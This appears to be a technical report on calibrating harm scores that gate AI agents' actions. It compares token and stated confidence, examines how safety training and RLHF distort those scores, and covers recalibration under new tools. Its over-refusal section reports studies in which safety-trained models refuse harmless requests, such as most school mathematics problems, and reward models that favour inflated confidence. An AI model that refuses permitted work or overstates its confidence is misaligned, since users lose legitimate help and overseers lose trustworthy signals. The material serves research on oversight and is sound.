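| Comparison | ECE: token | ECE: stated | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated |
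|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues, tuned models | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Kim and Kang, bare question | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Kim and Kang, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.235 | 0.623 | 0.661 |
| Zollo and colleagues, whole response | 0.197 | 0.268 | 0.655 | 0.635 |
| Zollo and colleagues, answer only | 0.296 | 0.268 | 0.622 | 0.635 |

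Neither token probabilities nor stated numbers always follow outcomes better. In Zollo and colleagues' comparison, which does better depends on whether the token score covers the whole response or only the final answer. Stated confidence was better calibrated for every model in Safety-Flag, but Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, found token probabilities consistently better calibrated.

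Reasoning before the answer may weaken the token score more than the stated number. When Merdjanovska and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason first, the AUROC of the token probability of its label fell from 0.623 to 0.529, while that of its stated confidence stayed at 0.66. This is probably because once the model has written a conclusion, the next token mostly repeats it, even if the reasoning was doubtful. Agents usually reason before they act, so a developer who wants a token score may do better to ask for a safe-or-unsafe verdict without reasoning.

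Training can also change which measure follows outcomes better. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with a calibration reward, its stated confidence ranked answers to unfamiliar questions better than the ordinary model's token probabilities did.

### What a fitted correction leaves

Calibration before any correction matters most to a developer who has no labeled outcomes. With enough labels, Platt scaling can remove most of the calibration error from either token probabilities or stated numbers. The two then differ mostly in how well they separate dangerous cases from safe ones.

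A corrected signal, like GPT's forecasts, can be well calibrated and still nearly useless. In Shen's tests, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-0.5B's stated confidence on science questions from 0.497 to 0.022, but the corrected scores separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.522).

Zollo and colleagues corrected token probabilities by isotonic regression, using agreement between pairs of sampled answers in place of correctness labels. ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069, and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.655 to 0.647. The share of 100 sampled answers that agreed with the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.836. Token probabilities and stated numbers evidently both miss a lot of information, although generating 100 proposals before every action would take an agent a lot of compute.

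A developer could use both signals as inputs to a logistic regression. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the model's internal activity just after an answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain, so stated confidence reflects more than those probabilities. The gain from combining signals may vary between tasks. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), adding stated confidence to a score based on the model's reasoning raised AUROC by 0.112 for Claude on one broad exam but by only 0.006 on a set of hard science questions, where Claude's stated numbers varied much more between requests.

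### Why bunched answers limit a correction

In one test by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B judged whether 872 film reviews were positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Cruz and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain why stated scores had a lower AUROC than token probabilities in their own study.

Suppose a checker gives 800 actions the same harm score, 0.01. Of these, 600 are file reads with a true risk of 0.001, and 200 are uploads with a true risk of 0.037. Together they should cause eight harms, so the score is perfectly calibrated. At the earlier costs of $5 per check and $1,000 per harm, a human checks every action scored above 0.005, so all 800 are checked, for $4,000. If the scores separated the two groups, the human would check only the uploads, for $1,000, and the reads would cause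 an expected loss of $600, for a total of $1,600. Correcting the stated score can't achieve this, because any correction would give all 800 actions the same new score.

Isotonic regression makes the bunching worse. In Shen's study, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20 to about five, while Platt scaling kept them all. Whole percentages are also too coarse for rare harms, because a checker that answers in them can't give a value between 0% and 1%, where the 0.5% threshold falls.

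Averaging repeated answers can recover some of the lost detail. Suppose the checker always writes 0.01 for a read, but for an upload it writes 0.05 on a quarter of requests and 0.01 on the rest. Over many requests, the uploads average 0.02, and a fitted correction can raise that to 0.037. With only four requests per action, about a third of the uploads would never get a 0.05 and would still look like reads. Averaging would not help at all if the checker wrote 0.01 every time for both actions.

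The measured gains are small. Averaging four answers raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.678 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.705 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about four times the cost, and did not improve ECE for either. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried weighting each digit the model could have written by its token probability:

score in percent = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

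A score can be calculated by weighting each possible digit by its token probability. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the units digit is certain to be 5, the score is 91 instead of 95. This method needed only one request and produced at least 630 distinct values on each set of texts. On the film reviews, reaching 98% accuracy meant setting aside 39.7% of the cases with the plain stated numbers, because no intermediate threshold was available, and 28.1% with the weighted numbers. However, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the method needs token probabilities, which some interfaces do not provide.

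### A test that would settle it for harm

None of these comparisons measures whether an agent's action causes harm. A direct test would collect token probabilities and stated numbers from one agent on the same actions. Before each action, the researchers would make two copies of the agent's context, ask for a safe-or-unsafe verdict in one and a probability of harm in the other, and then let the original agent continue without seeing either answer. They would run every action in an isolated environment regardless of its scores, because they couldn't observe the outcome of a blocked action.

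The researchers would then fit the same kind of correction to each signal, using the same labeled actions, and compare the results on new runs. They would need to report AUROC, ECE before correction, and both log loss and decision loss after correction. If the stated number follows outcomes better before correction but the token probability does so afterward, a developer without labeled harms should ask the model for a number, and one with enough to fit the correction should use the token probability.

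The test would have to be large. If 2% of actions cause harm, 5,000 test actions would include about 100 harms. An AUROC near 0.7 would then have a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.05 between the two signals, like the one in the census study, could still be due to chance.

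## How training for caution changes the scores

Instruction tuning pushed the token scores in the census study towards 0 and 1. Most models that control agents have also had safety training, which rewards them for refusing dangerous requests, giving warnings and flagging harmful content. Developers use this training to change what a model does, but it can also change the number the model gives when asked how likely an action is to cause harm.

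Safety training can distort the scores in three ways. They can move too close to 0 or 1. They can shift upwards, so that a 5% risk gets a score of 34%. Or their order can change, so that a harmless command containing the word "kill" scores higher than a dangerous upload that looks routine. A developer with enough labeled outcomes can tell these distortions apart by fitting Platt scaling's slope a and shift b, which are 1 and 0 for calibrated scores.

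| Distortion | Sign in labeled outcomes | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too extreme | Fitted slope a below 1 | Temperature scaling, Platt scaling |
| Scores lean towards "harmful" | Fitted shift b below 0 | Platt scaling, or a known shift |
| Scores reordered | AUROC lower than before training | A separate map for each type of action, a scorer trained on outcomes, or further training |

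With many labels, isotonic regression can also fix extreme or leaning scores. Temperature scaling can't remove a lean, as Safety-Flag's Llama model showed.

### A lean from weighting missed harms

A developer who fears missed harms more than false alarms can build that preference into the training loss. Suppose harmful examples weigh c times as much as harmless ones in log loss. If the true risk is p and the model reports s, the expected loss is

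−c × p × log s − (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when cp/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = cp / (cp + 1 − p)

With c = 10, the model does best by reporting a true risk of 5% as 34% and a true risk of 0.5% as 4.8%. In both cases the reported odds are ten times the true odds, so the logit is too high by log 10, or about 2.30. Subtracting 2.30 from the logit turns the 34% back into 5%. This correction needs no labeled harms, because the developer chose c and so knows the shift. Showing the model every harmful example ten times raises the logit by the same amount, and the same subtraction corrects it.

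The scores rank actions by their probability of harm only if every harm has the same weight. Suppose a developer weights harmful deletions by 10 and harmful payments by 100. A deletion with a 5% risk then gets a score of 34%, while a payment with a 1% risk gets 50%. That order may suit a gate, since it reflects the size of the harm as well as its probability. To recover the probabilities, however, the developer has to subtract a different amount from the log-odds for each type of action.

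### What reward training does to a score

Reinforcement learning changes scores differently. It usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, equal to a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Suppose the model answers "harmful" or "safe", and training changes its probability of answering "harmful" from s₀ to s. Training then maximizes

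s × r_harmful + (1 − s) × r_safe − β × [s log(s/s₀) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − s₀))]

where r_harmful and r_safe are the expected rewards for the two answers. Setting the slope to zero gives

logit(s) = logit(s₀) + (r_harmful − r_safe) / β

If the penalty is 10 for a missed harm and 1 for a false alarm, and the probability of harm is p, the expected reward is −10p for answering "safe" and −(1 − p) for answering "harmful". The second minus the first is 11p − 1. The table compares how this reward and weighted log loss change the scores of a model that was calibrated before training.

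| True risk | Log loss, c = 10 | Reward training, β = 2 | Reward training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.31% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 17% | 1.4% | 0.43% |
| 9.1% | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 71% | 31% | 73% |
| 50% | 91% | 90% | 99.99% |

Weighted log loss raises every score. Reward training raises scores above 1/11 (9.1%) and lowers those below it. At that level of risk, both answers earn the same average reward. The weaker the penalty, the further the scores move from 9.1%, until they are little more than yes-or-no answers.

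So training that penalizes missed harms ten times as heavily as false alarms can still make the scores for rare harms too low. With β = 2, a gate that sends actions scored above 0.5% to a human would let through actions with a true risk of up to about 0.8%.

The distortion varies with p, so Platt scaling can't remove it exactly. But a riskier action still gets a higher score because 11p − 1 grows with p, so isotonic regression could recover the probabilities. When all the risks are far below 9.1%, the shift is nearly constant at −1/β and Platt scaling works well.

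The scores may no longer rank actions by their true risk if the reward follows surface cues. Suppose the graders take off 2 extra points whenever the model labels a command as safe and the command contains the word "kill". At β = 2, this penalty adds 1 to the logit for those commands. A command that kills a frozen program, with a true risk of 2%, now scores 3.6%, while an upload with a true risk of 3% scores 2.2%.

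This derivation assumes that the model can adjust its answer to each case separately, and it applies only to the words that training rewards. Much safety training rewards refusals without ever having the model give a verdict or a probability. The effect of such training on a harm score depends on how much the model uses the same internal signals for refusing and for judging risk.

### Calibration after instruction tuning and RLHF

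The oldest evidence concerns confidence in answers to questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large base models gave well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. They also tested a model further trained to be helpful and harmless with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences grades the answers. This model looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions.

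The reward formula suggests why a single temperature can work. If both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1, the difference in reward is 2p − 1, and training pushes scores away from 50%. Near 50%, this multiplies the logit by about 1 + 1/(2β), which a temperature can undo. But the logit can't shift by more than 1/β, so the same temperature overcorrects scores far from 50%. A temperature that fixes exam answers could therefore exaggerate the risk of a rare harm. For example, with β = 1/3, which corresponds to a temperature of 2.5, training would turn a true risk of 2% into a score of 0.1%, and the temperature would then raise that score to 6%, three times the true risk.

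Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature can't repair.

In a later comparison of training stages, instruction tuning harmed calibration more than RLHF did. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured LLaMA-7B's token confidence in ordinary text, facts and exam answers. Tuning the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model, raised ECE the most, and calibration generally got worse with each pass through the data. A more varied set written by volunteers did less harm. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model did not make calibration significantly worse.

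That result probably makes RLHF look safer than it is. The RLHF stage used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and LoRA had also limited the damage from instruction tuning. The starting model was already miscalibrated, and the RLHF prompts were the Alpaca instructions, so the study provides little evidence about training a model to be cautious.

Longer fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked several models during fine-tuning, including Llama3-8B on science questions. ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. To counter this, they keep a copy of the early model and penalize the final model for moving too far from the early model's probabilities.

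RLHF can also inflate stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence in an answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before RLHF and clustered near the top afterwards. To find the cause, they gave reward models two copies of the same response, attaching a random confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the response.

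Across six sets of questions, ordinary RLHF generally raised accuracy but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered AUROC. The lower AUROC matters more because rescaling the scores can't undo it.

Leng and colleagues tested two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics with Llama3-8B, this lowered ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary RLHF. The other repair changes the reward directly:

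reward = grade + 2 × (grade − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

where confidence runs from 0 to 1. This also reduced ECE in their tests, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is a straight line in the stated confidence, so a model that expects an above-average grade earns the most by reporting 1, and one that expects a below-average grade earns the most by reporting 0.

RLHF would push harm scores towards 0 if the reward model favored confident statements that an action is safe, and towards 1 if it favored warnings. Leng and colleagues measured confidence in answers, so their results don't show which happens.

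### Harmless requests that models learn to refuse

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, a side effect called over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests reduced its rate of unsafe responses from 26% to 0.1%, while raising its refusal rate on the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest from 2% to 74%.

Training for caution can make models refuse even harmless prompts that don't look dangerous. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models on attacks that had worked against them. The refusal rate on plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 5.1% to 44–55% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Control training of the same kind, without the attacks, hardly changed these rates, so the attack data caused the increase.

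Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the problem to harmless wording in the harmful training examples. A request for help stealing documents from a filing cabinet also mentions an office, a cabinet and a list of steps, and the model learns to associate refusal with those details as well as with the theft. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. The filing-cabinet request became one about retrieving the documents legally.

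The experiment started with a version of Llama 3 already modified to refuse less. It refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples made up most of the training objective, it still refused 71%. Rewriting the requests until they had lost several original details lowered this to 45%.

The harmless examples came from Alpaca, which has little in common with the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 based on the cleaned-up requests, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows how often the model refused harmless prompts, and its last row shows how often harmful requests succeeded. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

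| Test set | Before safety training | After, with Alpaca | After, with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (user requests) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless prompts | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless but alarming) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests that succeeded | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

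Training on the matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics and database questions, but the model also let through more harmful requests. It still refused over half of the harmless prompts that looked most like harmful ones.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain mathematically how refusals spread from harmful requests to harmless ones. They track a logit for refusing, which is the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A training step on a harmful request also changes this logit for other requests. For harmless requests that looked alarming, the steps aligned more closely with refusing than with helping, so training on harmful requests tended to push the model towards refusing both kinds.

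They also found that more safety training can make a model refuse less. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless but alarming ones, each paired with a suitable answer. The model's rate of helpful answers on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 26% to 66%, while its safety score fell from 99.8% to 97.9% on one group of tests and stayed at 96% on another. The mix of examples therefore matters at least as much as the amount of training.

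Agents show similar effects. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) finds that wording can affect whether tool-using agents hold back. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed up to 20 examples of refusals in an agent's context before an ordinary task. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on these tasks rose from 0% to 14.8%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's reached only 0.8%. The tasks had not become more dangerous, although a record of refused requests might be a reason to trust the user less.

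### An inflated belief or a strict threshold

All these figures are refusal rates. In their paper on calibration failures, Hu and colleagues describe a refusal as the result of an implicit estimate of the chance of harm, and over-refusal as a sign that the estimate is too high.

But an accurate estimate combined with a strict threshold would produce the same refusals. Suppose a model refuses when its estimated risk exceeds t. Multiplying the odds of harm by ten has the same effect as dividing the odds at the threshold by ten, because

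logit(p) + log 10 > logit(t)

is the same condition as

logit(p) > logit(t) − log 10

So no number of refusals can tell the two explanations apart without a separate measure of what the model estimates.

Comparing errors across models also cannot separate higher estimates of harm from a stricter threshold, because either could make a model refuse more instructions, both harmful and harmless. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot. Among seven Claude models, those that carried out fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation −0.89), and the same was true of seven Gemini models (−0.82). Across all 72 models the correlation was −0.10, which suggests that the full set varies more than either family in how well models tell the two kinds of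 instruction apart.

*Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety in several languages, summarizes earlier experiments in which models had separate internal representations of harmfulness and refusal. After a jailbreak had stopped a model from refusing a request, the model could still represent the request as harmful.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which internal information affects refusal in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. He used 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments, copied parts of the model's internal state from one request to the other, and measured how much of the full effect each part reproduced. As he copied more of the model's moral information, the effect on its moral judgments rose to 66% of the full effect, while the effect on refusal stayed between 22% and 27% after the first few components.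 A single direction associated with harm reproduced 33% of the full effect on refusal.

OLMo-3's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow harm signal rather than on everything the model represents about right and wrong. But the sample was small, and a direct test of the gap between refusal and judgment did not rule out a gap of zero.

Llama-3.1-8B differed from OLMo-3. The moral information reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so Llama's refusals seem to draw on much broader information. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. GPT-OSS-20B resembled OLMo-3, but only in a correlational test.

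OLMo-3's developer has released versions from different stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when each part formed. The moral representation was almost complete by the end of pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text. Later training rotated it once but left it readable. The signal that controls refusal had only a weak precursor and formed mostly during post-training. This makes the strict-threshold explanation plausible, since training can build or adjust a refusal mechanism without erasing the model's existing representation of harm. It doesn't prove the explanation, because none of these signals is a calibrated probability that an action will cause harm.

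The wording of the training answers also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both. Those trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests, with safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. The refusal statement made so much difference that over-refusal probably doesn't come only from mistaken beliefs about which requests are dangerous.

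Agents' behavior is hard to explain with one belief and one threshold. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that in 33.6% of cases where a model issued a tool call for a harmful request, it then refused in writing in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that refusal rates in text are a poor guide to how safely a model acts with tools. Tang and colleagues found the same disconnect between judgment and action.

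The model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems had probably learned to refuse almost anything. A greatly inflated estimate of harm or a very strict threshold could also produce this result, but both are less likely. Refusals of harmless requests with alarming words are better evidence that a model overestimates harm. Yet Chen and colleagues found that these requests were visibly separate from harmful ones in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and overlapped with them more in later layers. This suggests that a scorer that uses the middle layers might rank such requests better than the model's own answer does, although the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences.

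The claim that agents over-refuse because they overestimate harm is therefore unproven, and overestimation probably doesn't explain most of the extreme cases. An agent that refuses too much may still have accurate harm scores, in which case a developer who subtracts a constant from them would make them too low.

### Caution in choices and in forecasts

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) measured both choices and forecasts in a finance study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful, honest, or all three. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After training for all three qualities, 98% of its answers were risk-averse.

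The researchers also asked the models how much of $10 they would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling or losing the money. The model with all three kinds of training made the most conservative investments. This looks like a stricter threshold for taking a risk, since the question stated the odds and a different belief about them can't easily explain the change.

But training also changed the models' forecasts. The models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether the companies would increase their capital spending. The average forecast score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after training for harmlessness and to 0.001 after training for all three qualities. These scores are forecasts of investment rather than harm, and they are not probabilities.

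The models trained for a single quality gave lower forecasts on average, but those forecasts explained later spending better than the original model's did, so shifting them upward could correct the lower level. Forecasts from the model trained for all three qualities no longer had a statistically significant relationship with spending on their own, and a shift cannot restore lost information. These results come from one base model and one kind of forecast, so it is unclear how often moderate training will help and heavy training will hurt.

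### The missing comparison for harm

No published study appears to check a model's harm probabilities against outcomes before and after safety training. The closest, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), tracked the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would refuse a toxic prompt, a prompt that only seemed toxic and an ordinary prompt during safety training. The model began to over-refuse early in training. But the probability of refusing isn't a forecast of harm, and three prompts are too few to measure calibration.

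Researchers could run the missing comparison on an open model such as OLMo-3. They would give the versions from just before and just after safety training the same kind of isolated test proposed for token probabilities and stated numbers, then compare the fitted slope, shift and AUROC.

Researchers would also need to record which actions each version of the model refuses. If the harm scores stayed the same but the model began to refuse at 2% instead of 20%, training lowered the refusal threshold. If refusals still began at 20% but the scores rose, training inflated the estimates. Training may well do both, and the mixture could differ between scores taken from token probabilities and scores the model states as numbers.

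### Putting caution in the number or in the threshold

For a single gate with fixed costs, it doesn't matter whether caution raises the score or lowers the threshold, but it does matter if the score is used for anything else. With c = 10, a gate that blocks actions with inflated scores above 50% makes the same decisions as one that blocks actions with true harm probabilities above 9.1%.

An operator who doesn't know that the score is inflated may count the cost of harm twice. In the earlier example, a $5 check was worthwhile for a $1,000 harm when the risk exceeded 0.5%. If the score already overstates the odds tenfold, the same threshold triggers a check at a true risk of about 0.05%, and the operator spends $5 to prevent an expected loss of 50 cents.

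Inflated scores also distort the estimated risk of a whole run. Twenty independent steps with a 0.5% risk each give a 9.5% chance of at least one harm. If each step gets the inflated score of 4.8%, the same calculation gives 62%. Dividing the odds by ten at the end gives 14%, which is still too high, so the scores have to be corrected before they are combined.

It would be better to report a probability along with an upper bound, and let the gate use the bound for severe harms, than to build caution into the probability itself. The bound can sit further above the probability when an action is unfamiliar, whereas a constant upward shift raises the log-odds of familiar, well-understood actions just as much. There is still a reasonable case for keeping some caution in the score. Many people and programs will act on a score without calculating a threshold, and someone who reads "5% risk" may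 approve an action that could destroy a company's records. A scorer may also miss dangers unlike anything in its training data, and a higher score gives some protection against that.

Weighting harmful examples more heavily can be useful during training. When harms are rare, the extra weight gives them more influence on the model, and a developer can subtract log c before anyone uses the scores. The effects of reward training are harder to undo, so it is safer to train the agent to refuse more cautiously and get the harm probability from a separate scorer. A copy of the model from before safety training is easy to obtain and could serve as that scorer if the developer tests its scores against outcomes.

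## Whether recalibration holds with new tools and environments

A developer can only check harm scores against past outcomes, which reflect the tools and accounts the agent had at the time. These often change: a company might connect a payment system, open the agent to customers or move it from a test server to a live one. A correction fitted last month may then no longer be accurate. Researchers call any such change a distribution shift. Three kinds matter for harm scores, and each affects a fitted correction differently.

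Sometimes only the base rate of harmful actions changes. Suppose a developer fits a correction on staged tasks, where half of the agent's actions are harmful, and then gives the agent to office staff, where only 1% of its actions are harmful. If the harmful actions are rarer but otherwise look the same, every score is too high by the same amount on the logit scale, and the scores still rank actions as well as before.

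Unfamiliar tools are a harder problem. An agent that has only handled files might gain a tool that issues refunds. Its raw scores for refunds could be far too low while its scores for file operations stay accurate, but a single fitted map applies the same correction to any two actions with the same raw score. The ranking of refunds relative to file operations can also be wrong, even if the model ranks refunds correctly among themselves.

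The same command can also have different consequences on different systems. Deleting a customer record does little damage on a system with nightly backups, but the loss is permanent on a system without them. If nothing the agent has read mentions backups, its raw score is the same on both systems, so any recalibration based only on that score will be wrong on at least one of them.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

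Bayes' rule splits the odds of harm into the evidence from the action and the base rate π:

P(harm | action) / P(no harm | action) = [P(action | harm) / P(action | no harm)] × [π / (1 − π)]

When only the base rate changes, the first bracket stays the same. Taking logarithms and subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

new logit = old logit + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_old / (1 − π_old))

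A score of 0.90 learned on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. If 1% of actions are harmful in deployment, the base odds of harm fall from 1 to 1/99, so the odds become 9/99 and the score becomes 0.083. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.01. The earlier threshold of 0.005 for a human check corresponds to about 0.33 on the balanced scale, so the developer should check every action that scores above 0.33.

The formula requires the new base rate. If 1,000 labeled actions include ten harms, the estimated log-odds of harm have a standard error of about 0.3, so the corrected odds could easily be off by a third. Without labels, the developer can guess a base rate, use it to correct the scores, take their average as the next guess and repeat until the guess stops changing. This works only if the old scores were calibrated and only the base rate has changed.

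When the first bracket also changes, the formula needs another term, the logarithm of the ratio of the bracket's new value to its old value. That term varies from action to action, so no constant can replace it. Suppose a tenth of an agent's actions are deletions and the rest are reads. On a system with backups, 1% of deletions and 0.1% of reads cause harm, and the scores match these rates. The agent then moves to a system without backups, where 40% of deletions cause harm and the rate for reads is still 0.1%.

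The base rate has risen from 0.19% to 4.09%, so the formula multiplies all the odds by 22. Deletions get a score of 18%, less than half their true risk, and reads get 2.2%, 22 times their true risk, so a human would now check every read. With the uncorrected scores, a human would check all the deletions and none of the reads, which is still the right decision. An unfamiliar tool causes the same problem if it raises the overall rate of harm, because the formula then raises the scores of familiar tools too.

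LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, keeps the base rate separate from the evidence. It hides parts of the text and measures the log-probability of reconstructing them, once with the label "unsafe" and once with the label "safe", rather than predicting a verdict. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the logit of its score, assuming half of all texts are unsafe. A developer who knows that only 1% are unsafe can subtract 4.6 from that logit.

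LLaDA-Guard was trained on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe, from two collections. On benchmarks held out of that training, its average ECE was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Its calibration therefore seems to carry over better to new collections of text, although it ranked cases slightly less well, with an average of 92.7 compared with 94.1 on a ranking measure where 100 is perfect. These tests contain no agent actions, and an average calibration error of 0.0875 is far too large for a threshold of 0.005.

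### Held-out datasets and unseen agents

More varied data gave worse results. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is correct. They used 13 datasets, including jailbreaks, ordinary requests and documents with hidden malicious instructions. In each run, they trained on 12 and tested on the remaining one.

A fine-tuned Phi-4 judging GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts had the lowest ECE of any estimator and guard pairing, at 0.206. Always answering "correct" would have given an ECE of 0.307. Phi-4 still ranked the verdicts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.781 for this guard and 0.732 and 0.766 for the other two. But a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of only 0.554 on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, barely better than guessing.

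A base-rate shift probably causes part of the calibration error. Granite Guardian, one of the guards, missed 59% of harmful inputs on average and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. Its verdicts are therefore right much more often on a dataset of ordinary requests than on one made up entirely of attacks, and an estimator that has learned the average accuracy will be wrong about both. The formula above could remove some of that error. Faulkner and colleagues describe fitting temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the training datasets and applying them unchanged to the held-out one. A developer would want to know how well this works, but they report calibration only for the raw scores.

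They recommend using the scores to rank verdicts rather than treating them as probabilities. With the best estimator for each guard, an operator could accept 24% to 36% of verdicts at an error rate of at most 10%. But choosing the threshold required labels from the held-out datasets, so an operator without labels from the new setting could rank the verdicts but couldn't tell which threshold would keep the error rate within that limit.

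*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) changed the agent instead of the dataset. The audited predictor reads an unfinished coding run and estimates the probabilities that it will succeed or fail. It stops the run once either probability, after Platt scaling, reaches 0.95. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it to a tenth, repeating this for all ten. Every agent worked on the same 500 tasks, so the audit didn't test the predictor on new kinds of work.

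When the predictor expected success, it was overconfident by only 1.9 percentage points on average. When it expected failure, it was overconfident by 10.6 points, with a mean confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 85%. Some errors were larger than these averages. For example, when the predictor was about 97% sure that gpt-5-mini would succeed, the agent succeeded 78% of the time.

Cao then applied the base-rate correction, using each new agent's actual success rate, which a developer would not normally know. The average gap for failure predictions fell from 0.106 to 0.042. One agent accounts for nearly all of this improvement, so the result is not strong support for the formula. Every run by gemini-3-pro in the test had succeeded, so all 25 predictions that it would fail were wrong. With a base rate of zero failures, the formula changes those predictions to zero. Without that agent, the average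 gap was already about 0.042 before the correction.

Three gaps above 0.10 remained after the correction. The two that Cao examined most closely persisted when the training agents changed. Requiring more confidence before stopping didn't help gpt-5-mini, whose gap grew from 0.11 to 0.17 as the stopping threshold rose from 0.90 to 0.975. Most agents had smaller gaps. When one predictor judged two unseen agents, their gaps typically differed by 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure. The gap for a new agent could therefore be small, but a developer would need labeled runs to find out.

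Cao also trained predictors on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, to see whether the same agents caused problems there. For gpt-5-mini, the predictor's confidence was never high enough to forecast a success. For the other agent, 45 failure predictions gave a gap of 0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.26. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish whether there is a gap.

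### Search and code move confidence in opposite directions

New tools can change an agent's confidence even when they don't change how dangerous its actions are. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. One answered without tools, one was prompted to use a tool, and one had learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning. The tool was web-style search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table shows each version's average stated confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

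| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something, and an agent can mistake finding a page for finding the answer. When a program crashes, the agent has a clear sign that something is wrong.

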